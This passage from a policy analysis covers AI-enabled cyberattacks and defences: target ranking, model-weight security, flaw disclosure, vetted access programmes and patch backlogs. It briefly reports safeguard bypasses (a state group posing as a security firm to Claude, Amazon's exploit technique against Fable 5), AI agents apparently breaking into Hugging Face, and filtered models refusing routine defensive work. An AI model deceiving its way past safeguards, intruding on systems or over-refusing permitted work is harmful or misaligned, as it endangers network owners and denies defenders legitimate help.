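The record of cyber attacks in war fits this view. In *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026), Bahrami, Chang and colleagues found battlefield effects only where the attacker was far stronger, as Russia was in Georgia in 2008 and the United States was in Venezuela. Caracas briefly lost power as US forces went in. Russia's 2022 cyber attacks on Ukraine's communications and energy systems had limited effects, and Ukraine recovered quickly.

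Yet Bahrami and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about AI. They attribute the poor record to human limits on how fast analysts can study targets, how many campaigns a team can run, and how soon it can replace a used-up tool. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise estimates that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. If labour was the limit, AI could remove it. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. For example, if engineers need six hours to repair a power cut, a single attack is a nuisance, but a new one every five hours would keep the power off.

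Both sides may be partly right, because much of the intelligence about a target comes from hacking. In the 2025 campaign, Claude mapped networks and sorted stolen databases. AI will therefore probably help attackers when the information they lack is in files on a network, but much less when they have to experiment on physical equipment.

Later findings have already weakened part of Maschmeyer's argument. He wrote in April 2026 that models struggle to produce original work in the more difficult kinds of hacking. AISI has since reported that two OpenAI models did original security research to take over a hardened network. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google* that the company had found AI-discovered flaws more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, so AI isn't finding only minor bugs. But AISI's network had no active defenders, and Maschmeyer's claim about deception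 is still unresolved.

Both sides expect more attacks, so counting them won't show which side is right. The success rate against well-defended targets chosen in advance would be more useful evidence, as would how long AI-run intrusions stay hidden compared with those run by people. An intelligence agency could measure both by giving skilled teams the same defended network with and without a model. The claim about war needs stronger evidence, namely that a state has repeatedly caused damage on schedule against an opponent of similar strength. A lack of attacks would prove little, because AI may add little or defences may have improved, as Maschmeyer suggests, but states may also be saving their access for later.

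The dispute affects how many sites need state-grade protection. If Maschmeyer is right, even a strong state can work on only a few hard targets at a time, so a short list of protected sites is enough. If Bahrami and colleagues are right, the list has to be longer and recovery has to be faster.

### Ranking a few critical targets

No government can protect everything against a state attacker, and AI may widen the gap between what attackers and defenders can afford. CNAS expects the strongest models to need so much computing power that defenders may be unable to run them across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part of those systems.

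Ranking works best in the concentrated period because the attacker's aims are fairly predictable. A ministry can ask which systems a hostile state would most want to stop in the first week of a war. It can then compare them by the loss per day multiplied by the days needed to restore service. A pumping station that costs the region $2 million a day and takes 20 days to restore represents a loss of $40 million. An office system that costs $5 million a day but is back in two days represents $10 million, so the pumping station comes first although its daily loss is smaller. (These figures are only an illustration, and deaths need a separate column.)

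Such a list can easily miss the connections between systems. NotPetya's operators reached their first victims through a tax program that few people would have called critical infrastructure. A neglected open-source library can give attackers a similar way in, so the ranking has to include suppliers and shared software. The list also protects nobody until operators get help. A 2026 paper from Aspen Digital criticises the US government for prioritising restrictions on models over assistance to infrastructure operators.

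Ranking potential targets by how critical they are remains partly useful after the capability spreads. A pumping station is still critical, but criminals choose victims whose defenses are weak, so the ranking no longer predicts who will be attacked.

### Searching for intruders already inside

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. An organisation high on the list needs to search its network as if a state is already inside. Searchers look for unexplained accounts, logins at odd times, and machines that have started connecting to each other for no business reason. They can also plant decoys, such as a fake server that no employee would use. When they find an intruder, they remove the access and learn how the intruder got in. Other organisations can use that knowledge if they hear of it.

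Searching for hidden access is the only hedge here that deals directly with cases like Volt Typhoon, and it is most useful before a crisis. But such access is hard to find. Dubber and Lazar list several breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection, including the 2024 theft of AT&T data. An agent that sends out only a little data would be even harder to detect. Automated searches can also raise so many false alarms that staff start to ignore the real ones.

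AI also makes a single search less useful. If breaking in becomes easy, a state that loses one foothold can soon gain another, so defenders have to repeat the search or make it continuous. Continuous monitoring stays useful after the capability spreads, but an occasional hunt for long-term intruders becomes somewhat less useful, because a ransomware gang usually wants its money soon and may have finished before the next search.

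### Isolating control systems

A control system runs physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Isolating it stops an intruder who is already in the office network from reaching it. The usual method is segmentation, which divides a network into zones and permits only a few necessary connections between them. The strictest form is an air gap, where there is no connection at all. An attacker then has to bring something across physically, such as an infected USB stick, which an AI agent can't do by itself.

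In a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 16 per cent of organisations had air-gapped their control or safety systems. Managers want live production data and suppliers want to do maintenance remotely, so operators gradually reconnect isolated systems. Dubber and Lazar blame cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in existing digital safeguards for the neglect of segmentation and similar measures. Segmentation may only slow a capable attacker, and the delay is of little use if nobody monitors the connections between zones.

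Isolation can be temporary. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) describes an investment bank that disconnected from the internet for a week in January 2003, while the SQL Slammer worm was spreading, and used the time to patch its machines. An operator could prepare to do the same with a control network by deciding who may order the disconnection and practising running without the link. Without practice, the people in charge may hesitate and disconnect too late.

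Isolation keeps its full value after offensive AI capability spreads. It works against a criminal with a downloaded model as well as against a state, and open-weight models have so far been weakest at the long attacks needed to get through a segmented network.

### Keeping manual operation possible

Unlike the other measures, which make a successful attack less likely, manual operation makes one less harmful. Its value therefore doesn't depend on guessing how good the attacker's model is. Dubber and Lazar recommend that water and energy systems be able to fall back on local control by people, with mechanical fail-safes, paper or other offline copies of critical records, and recovery procedures that work without the compromised network. They want a utility that has lost its computers to be able to deliver some water or power while it rebuilds them, but they aren't asking for a general return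 to manual work.

The limits on manual operation are mostly human. Someone has to know how to work the valves, and that knowledge is lost when experienced staff retire. A crew that can run one plant by hand can't run ten at once, which matters if agents attack many sites together. British hospitals fell back on manual work during WannaCry and still had to cancel thousands of appointments.

Some systems have no safe manual mode. A large ship or an aircraft can't just stop wherever it is. In 2024 a cargo ship that had lost propulsion brought down a bridge in Baltimore, which will cost $4 billion to $5 billion to replace. That was an accident, but an attacker who disabled a ship at the wrong moment could do similar damage. A payments network also lacks a manual mode, because without its computers there is hardly anything left to operate.

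Where feasible, manual operation is the clearest no-regret measure among these hedges, because it also helps after storms, equipment failures and bad software updates. It keeps all its value after offensive AI capability spreads.

### Protecting the model weights

The hedges so far protect possible victims. Securing a model's weights protects the concentrated period itself, which a theft could cut short.

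Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out how to do this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, according to a summary on the website of the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. It also defines five security levels (SL), each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
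|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At SL4 a developer keeps the weights in isolated storage, runs a programme to guard against disloyal or blackmailed staff, and hires testers with intelligence experience to try to break in. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. If the weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out only ten gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy them, and somebody has a fair chance of noticing in that time.

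Developers appear to be well short of this. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few doing some SL4 work. The talk is undated and the estimate is the speaker's own, but if it is roughly right, a determined intelligence agency could probably steal most frontier models. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. multipliercg notes in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that laboratories' security teams want better protection but try to avoid slowing development.

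Even perfect security can't keep a capability in a few hands once another developer publishes an equally good model. If that happens five months after the first model appears, theft on the first day deprives defenders of up to five months of preparation, while theft in the sixth month gives the attacker very little. Securing model weights therefore loses more value than any other hedge when a capability spreads, but the same security then protects the next model. A laboratory that starts work on SL5 now should think of it as protection for models it hasn't trained yet.

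### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

A government that finds a zero-day can keep it secret for its spies to use or tell the software's maker. If it keeps the flaw secret, everyone who runs the software stays exposed, including the country's own hospitals and banks. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) recalls that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they thought them so dangerous. Daniel and his co-author, Healey, argue that AI now finds so many flaws that the process must change.

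The trade-off can be put in simple terms. Let *v* be what the flaw is worth to the government each month, *λ* the chance each month that a hostile outsider finds it too, and *H* the harm if that happens. Keeping the flaw pays only while

*v* > *λH*

Suppose that keeping the flaw secret is worth $1 million a month (*v*) and that the loss if outsiders find it is $50 million (*H*). The gain equals the expected loss when the chance of outsiders finding it (*λ*) is 2 per cent a month. If the chance is 1 per cent, the government gains $1 million a month for an expected loss of $0.5 million, and keeping the flaw secret makes sense. If the chance rises to 10 per cent once a good model is available to everyone, the expected loss is $5 million a month, and keeping it secret is foolish. Real values are far less certain, but the case for secrecy clearly weakens as outsiders become more likely to find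 the flaw.

Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives a reason to expect *λ* to rise. People searching for flaws by hand sampled the code sparsely, so two teams could easily find different things. AI searches more densely, which makes two searchers more likely to find the same flaw. Even before AI, a holder could be wrong to think it had a monopoly. The Chinese group Buckeye was using a variant of an NSA hacking tool more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked the original.

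A short lag also limits how long a government can keep a flaw secret. If outsiders will have a model able to find the flaw in *G* months, and it takes *P* months from disclosure until most users have installed a fix, the government can wait at most *G* − *P* months before disclosing if most users are to be protected in time. With a five-month lag and three months for patching, it can wait two months, whereas the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. If the flaw is in industrial equipment that takes more than five months to patch, the government should disclose it at once. These are upper limits, because the lag starts when the first model that can find the flaw is released, and the government may discover the flaw later.

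There is still a case for keeping some flaws secret. A flaw in an obscure product used mainly by a hostile military may be very valuable and put few of the government's own citizens at risk. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that companies using AI to find and patch flaws could shrink the stock that government hackers depend on. Scarcity could make each remaining flaw more valuable, and agencies would be tempted to hoard what they had left, but the same automated searches would be likely to find those flaws too.

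After offensive AI capability spreads, disclosing a flaw keeps its value better than almost anything else a government can do with it, because a fix works against every attacker. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and then fixed them. Attackers can never use those flaws again, as Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) notes.

But software makers can handle only so many reports at once. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, a Microsoft presentation in May 2026 showed that Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in one product, SharePoint, in April. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. A government that reports every flaw it knows about at once may delay the most important fixes, so it should say which flaws it considers urgent.

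The US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, in July 2026. It operates out of the Treasury and builds on a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that dates from 1988, according to AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

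Old products that no longer get updates are a harder case, and Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) names them as a growing risk. If nobody will write a patch, publishing the flaw mainly helps attackers. The government can instead warn the operators privately, so they can isolate or replace the equipment before others find the same flaw.

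## Using the interval: delaying spread and equipping defenders first

Governments and AI developers can delay the spread of a capability by restricting who gets a model, and they can use the interval to give defenders the model early. In 2026 they tried both. The two aims can conflict, because a restriction that keeps a model from attackers may also keep it from defenders.

### Preventing spread or adapting to it

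Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made an unusually explicit case for preventing spread in a 2025 paper, which is the main target of Toner's criticism. They argue that AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will certainly try, and that existing defences can't reliably stop them. Because a single success could kill thousands or even millions, they conclude that such people must be kept from getting the models. They propose tracking where advanced chips go, protecting model weights from theft, and building in safeguards that make models refuse to help with attacks.

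Toner accepts all of this except the conclusion. Once a fixed capability exists, matching it gets cheaper every year, so the controls have to cover more people. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Chip controls can likewise limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone with eight graphics processors in a basement. If a government kept trying to enforce them, the controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

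Toner's alternative is to treat the interval as an adaptation buffer and work hard during it. Governments could teach infrastructure operators what is coming and help them change their security practices. Software firms could build the newest capabilities into defensive products before attackers get those capabilities, and somebody could plan how a whole economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this work needs no AI. Toner offers these measures as illustrations, since she is not a security specialist.

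She also admits that adaptation can fail. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, alongside economic or political turmoil. The buffer might be too short, or infrastructure operators might find the necessary changes too hard. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. This has since partly happened with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on a base model that was already public.

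There is little disagreement about a short delay. Toner favours keeping new models private for a time and releasing open equivalents later. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want about the same thing: a year or two before open release, protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders. Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to want to prevent access indefinitely, which would include a short delay. A planner can therefore leave the long-run argument unresolved and ask what drawbacks a particular delay has and what defenders will do with the time. A delay of a year or two would be far longer than any achieved in 2026, when the lag was a matter of months.

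### How differential access works

Differential access means giving vetted defenders a powerful model before everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. A 2025 proposal distinguished three degrees of strictness. A developer can promote a weakly capable model to everyone. It can check who uses a more dangerous model and control what they do with it. It can refuse the most dangerous models to everyone except a handful of defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer or a government runs the model, and uses it to carry out test attacks on, for example, a power company's network without giving the company access to the model.

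Which defenders to equip first depends on how much relies on them and whether they can use the model safely. The maker of an operating system meets both criteria. A rural water utility is critical to its region but may have nobody who can run the model, so it needs a finished product or a service. An independent researcher may not protect any important network but may still find flaws in software that millions of people use.

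Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), gives a practical example of vetting. The programme took its present form on October 6 and has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
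| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All applicants prove their identity and describe their security work. A firm that wants to run test attacks must also show evidence of competence, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for a recent discovery. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

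What a user can do depends heavily on their access tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user and 46 for a user with Defense Access. They blocked none for a user with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Most approved defenders therefore get help with analysis but little help with imitating an attacker.

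In return, users accept monitoring. Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse, and it may withdraw access at its sole discretion. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless the organisation gets separate permission to serve customers. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. The application requirements cover identity, competence and account security, but they don't oblige users to fix the flaws they find.

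Attackers can gain access meant for defenders. Anyone who steals an approved user's credentials gets that user's privileges, which is why Anthropic has required users to replace the keys their programs use at least every seven days. Applicants can also lie, as the Chinese state-sponsored group did in 2025 when it told Claude that it worked for security firms. Requiring certificates and business records makes that lie harder to sustain, though an intelligence agency can presumably set up a real company with real certificates. Attackers can also use the results of defensive work, because during the patch gap they may need only a weaker model to exploit a flaw that a stronger one found.

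The opposite failure is to exclude defenders who need access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By early June, a little over 200 companies and governments had it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had mainly selected suppliers, and for most of its partners it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access because a supplier's fix protects all its customers, but it doesn't help a hospital whose weakness is a badly configured network.

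The October programme is much more open, but its entry requirements still favour organisations that are already well run. From December 15, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login methods, which many small organisations lack. Security firms may be able to fill this gap. Anthropic lets approved firms use the model on a customer's behalf and hand over results that the firm's staff have reviewed, or build products in which the customer never instructs the model directly. Anthropic began offering the abilities of Mythos 5 through security partners in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). For trailing-edge organisations, this indirect access probably matters more than direct access of their own.

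OpenAI gave more people access from the start. In April it opened a cyber version of GPT-5.4 to thousands of developers, according to Neowin. In May it gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of a stronger version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's defence programme, Daybreak, initially had three tiers: the standard model for general work, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified security staff, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under controlled conditions. By August it had two tiers, Blue and Red, and only Red included the new GPT-5.6-Cyber (McCann, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*).

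The models offered to vetted users may not be much more skilled than the standard ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scores 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, compared with 81.8 per cent for standard GPT-5.5. Vetted users probably gain mainly a model that refuses less. If so, an attacker who gets past the standard model's safeguards obtains most of the same ability, so vetting protects against misuse only as well as those safeguards do.

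### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of whether early access leads to safer software. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. In October, The Hacker News reported on a later survey of some of the partners, which raised the total to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

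Nobody outside the partner companies knows how many of these flaws they have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing each flaw. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier considers the missing detail a serious problem and objects that Anthropic is asking the public to trust the company.

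The open-source part is easier to check. Anthropic scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and reports flaws to the maintainers. By May 22 it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, the usual period before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers patch without issuing a notice. Many were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

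Six months later the gap was wider. The figures below cover flaws of every severity and are based on readings of Anthropic's public records by Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and by KIberblick.

| Open-source flaws | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, mostly unchecked | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 2,550 | 5,087 |
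| Patched by maintainers | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list | 202 | 217 |

The last two rows are the subject of a dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the bottom row and concludes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while maintainers fixed only 15. KIberblick objects that the row above is the better measure, because it includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. On that measure maintainers fixed 208 flaws in the two months. This is a good deal better than 15, but it is still one fix for every 57 new findings. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and promotes its products in the same article.)

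Many findings may also not be worth fixing. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 per cent to be real, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to repair. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainer of cURL spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found only one vulnerability, a minor one. False alarms leave volunteers less time to fix other flaws.

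Flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them also own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7. That model was public, so these firms did not need access to a restricted one. Careful checking also helps. KIberblick runs a small search for flaws in open-source software, and it verifies each flaw and supplies proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings, compared with about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported. KIberblick has an interest in the comparison, and its findings cover only 15 projects, but the difference is large.

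None of these figures shows how many users have installed the fixes.

### The June 2026 restriction

The US government tried to delay the spread by restricting access to one model, which Anthropic had released in two forms on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with fewer. Three days later, a Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

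The government has not published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it is probably based on a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Fox Business reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

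Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as nothing new. On this evidence, the order withheld almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. It may have stopped someone from finding and using a worse bypass in those weeks, though none is publicly known.

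Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some lost it for longer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a June 26 letter from the Commerce Secretary that restored access only for "certain trusted partners", all of them US companies and agencies. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

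The government gained something from the delay. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and promised officials earlier access to future models for testing. But the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and security staff were already complaining that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the episode otherwise left everyone where they had been two weeks before.

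The order's main defect as a way of giving defenders time was that it sorted people by nationality. British and American banks securing their own software both lost access, although neither posed the threat. An order that exempted vetted defenders from the first day would have achieved the same delay with less harm to defenders. Anthropic doesn't dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wants a legal process with published rules. Such rules would also let planners find out in advance whether they would keep their tools.

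### Z.ai's two-week hold

In August, Z.ai waited before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

Z.ai planned to spend part of the two weeks strengthening its safeguards, which is a poor use of the time when anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Giving selected partners early access was a better use, but two weeks is short. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. At that pace, a flaw that a partner reported on the first day of the hold would have been fixed at about the time the weights were released, and users would still have had to install the fix. A fix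 for a flaw found on the tenth day would have come after the release. Z.ai also announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give their developers access to the model. Such audits give the most protection if they finish before the release.

### Does restriction disarm defenders?

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to restricted models such as Mythos, arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers. The argument is somewhat stronger after the events of June, because no government order can switch off a model that runs on a team's own machines. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 in July to defend itself against OpenAI agents that had broken into its systems.

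Joshua Saxe goes further, arguing in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restriction weakens defenders more than attackers. He reasons that skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they choose, so better models add little for them. They also avoid closed models, where the developer's staff may notice and block them, and use open ones with the safety training removed. Restricting a closed model therefore takes it mainly from defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe would make closed models widely available but monitor their use closely. He would also have American laboratories publish stronger open-weight models, because he thinks this is less risky than the West running its infrastructure on models that China controls.

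Others doubt that defenders would benefit first. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He opposes any open release of dangerous capabilities (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Researchers at FAR.AI also found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two leading closed models, but only the developer of a closed model can repair it for all users at once.

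One of Saxe's two proposals is wide, monitored access to closed models. This is reversible, and the evidence from 2026 mostly favours it. Defenders lost two weeks to the June order, which apparently hindered attackers very little, and businesses patched thousands of flaws once they had a usable tool. Saxe's premise that attackers avoid closed models is too strong, since the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used one. But Anthropic caught that group, which supports the case for monitoring.

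A mistaken release of weights is more serious, because nobody can reverse it as Washington reversed its June order after 18 days. The harm from a release depends on what is already available. If an equally capable open model exists, another one helps attackers little, and a Western version may well be safer to run than a Chinese one. If the new model is clearly better than any other open one, its release ends the interval for that capability. Saxe replies that the capability will spread anyway. That is probably true, but defenders still working through a backlog of flaws would prefer that it spread later.

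### Whether defenders use the time

A delay protects people only through the work that defenders finish during it. In September and October, open-source maintainers patched about 100 flaws per month that Anthropic's scans had found. At that rate, a two-week delay would allow about 50 more fixes. The partners' unpublished repairs to their own products may provide far more protection, but the open-source figure suggests that a short delay achieves little where defenders lack the staff to use it.

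About half of the reports that had reached open-source maintainers by November were sent after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. Anthropic acknowledges that human checking was the bottleneck. In some cases it had confirmed a flaw but did not yet have the capacity to report it. The first interval was also shorter than Anthropic had forecast. On June 2, it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview on some tests, was available for download less than three months later.

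Anthropic has tried to correct the imbalance. In June it said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Since October 8, open-source projects have been able to sign up for scans, and at their request it has sent nearly 5,000 reports without checking them first. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves, and they were already short of time. In late October, cURL stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what its maintainers called an "avalanche".

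A developer or government that plans a delay would do better to arrange the repair work before the delay begins. It can pay people to check findings and write patches, agree with maintainers how many reports they can handle, and report the most dangerous flaws first. If the reports are ready on the first day, even two weeks can be enough to write some important fixes. If the search for flaws starts only when the delay does, most fixes will arrive after attackers have the model.

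## Hedges once the capability is widely available

Once criminals and individuals can use an offensive AI capability, restricting access no longer gives defenders extra time, and they can't plan around the aims of a few states. Attacks also start to reach organisations that intelligence services would have no reason to target. Many of these organisations will do little to protect themselves, so defences that work without their help are especially important.

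### What changes with many attackers

Now that attackers can run capable open models out of developers' sight, Saxe expects a black market in which some criminals run the models and others pay to use them, much as they already trade malware and stolen passwords. A gang that paid for access wouldn't need its own hardware or much skill.

Criminals also have less reason than states to hold back. A state may want to keep its access secret for years, but a gang that wants a ransom has to make the damage visible. Gangs hold back mainly because they fear arrest, and sometimes because a home government that wants no diplomatic trouble puts pressure on them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI to weaken both restraints. Investigators identify attackers partly by their reused malware, working hours and habits, whereas an AI agent can write fresh code and work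 around the clock. Even attackers who want to limit the damage can misjudge it. The 2021 ransomware attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline set off panic buying of petrol, and the alleged attackers then denied that they had meant to cause a fuel shortage.

Losses are also more likely to come all at once. Many organisations run the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. Human attackers had to break into these organisations a few at a time, unless they had a worm like WannaCry. AI agents could break into thousands of networks in the same week, and the victims would all need the same few repair firms. Suppose a firm can restore two clients at a time and each takes three days. If an attack hits all 30 of its clients together, the last ones wait 45 days instead of three.

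Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that if a few AI systems write most new software, unrelated companies may end up with the same mistakes in their code. A weakness in a widely used AI defender could also expose all its customers. Lohn adds that developers could reduce the problem by telling the systems to vary their work.

### Why attackers left weak organisations alone

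Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge" for organisations that run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. Such organisations are common. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

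Most of these businesses have nevertheless escaped serious attack. Murphy and Stone's explanation is that skilled attackers were scarce. People had to choose the target, adapt the exploit and find their way around each network, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to do this. If *c* is the cost of an attack, *q* the chance that it succeeds and *V* what it earns, an attack is worthwhile only when

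*qV* > *c*

Take a clinic that would pay a ransom of $20,000, with a 10 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. The expected earnings are $2,000. If the attack needs $5,000 of skilled labour, nobody bothers. If an AI agent can do it for $500, the clinic becomes a target although nothing about it has changed. (The figures are invented.)

This explanation rests on indirect evidence, namely that many companies are poorly defended and relatively few disasters have occurred. Attackers may also have trouble getting paid, not just breaking in. Murphy and Stone note that WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. If getting paid is hard, cheaper break-ins will increase the number of attacks by less than the formula suggests. Victims would still have to repair their systems after an attack, whether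 or not the attacker was paid.

Large companies can be trailing-edge too. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted the credit agency Equifax, which circulated the warning and installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and make a complete inventory of its systems, but it had not finished either job. The attackers worked for the Chinese state, so the theft provides little evidence about criminals, but a criminal with a good scanning tool could have found the same forgotten application.

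Companies commonly raise their security spending only after an attack. Equifax, for example, overhauled its security after the theft of its data. This can work when attacks are rare. But if thousands of organisations are attacked within a few months, they will all try to hire from a workforce that is already too small, and Murphy and Stone expect many to find nobody. Even with enough staff, replacing old systems can take years.

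### Does more effort on both sides favour attack or defence?

AI lets both attackers and defenders search for flaws much harder than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both increase their efforts. In their model, a product has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker spends *A* and the defender *D*, and they search independently. The expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is

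*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

With 10 flaws and equal effort, the result rises and then falls.

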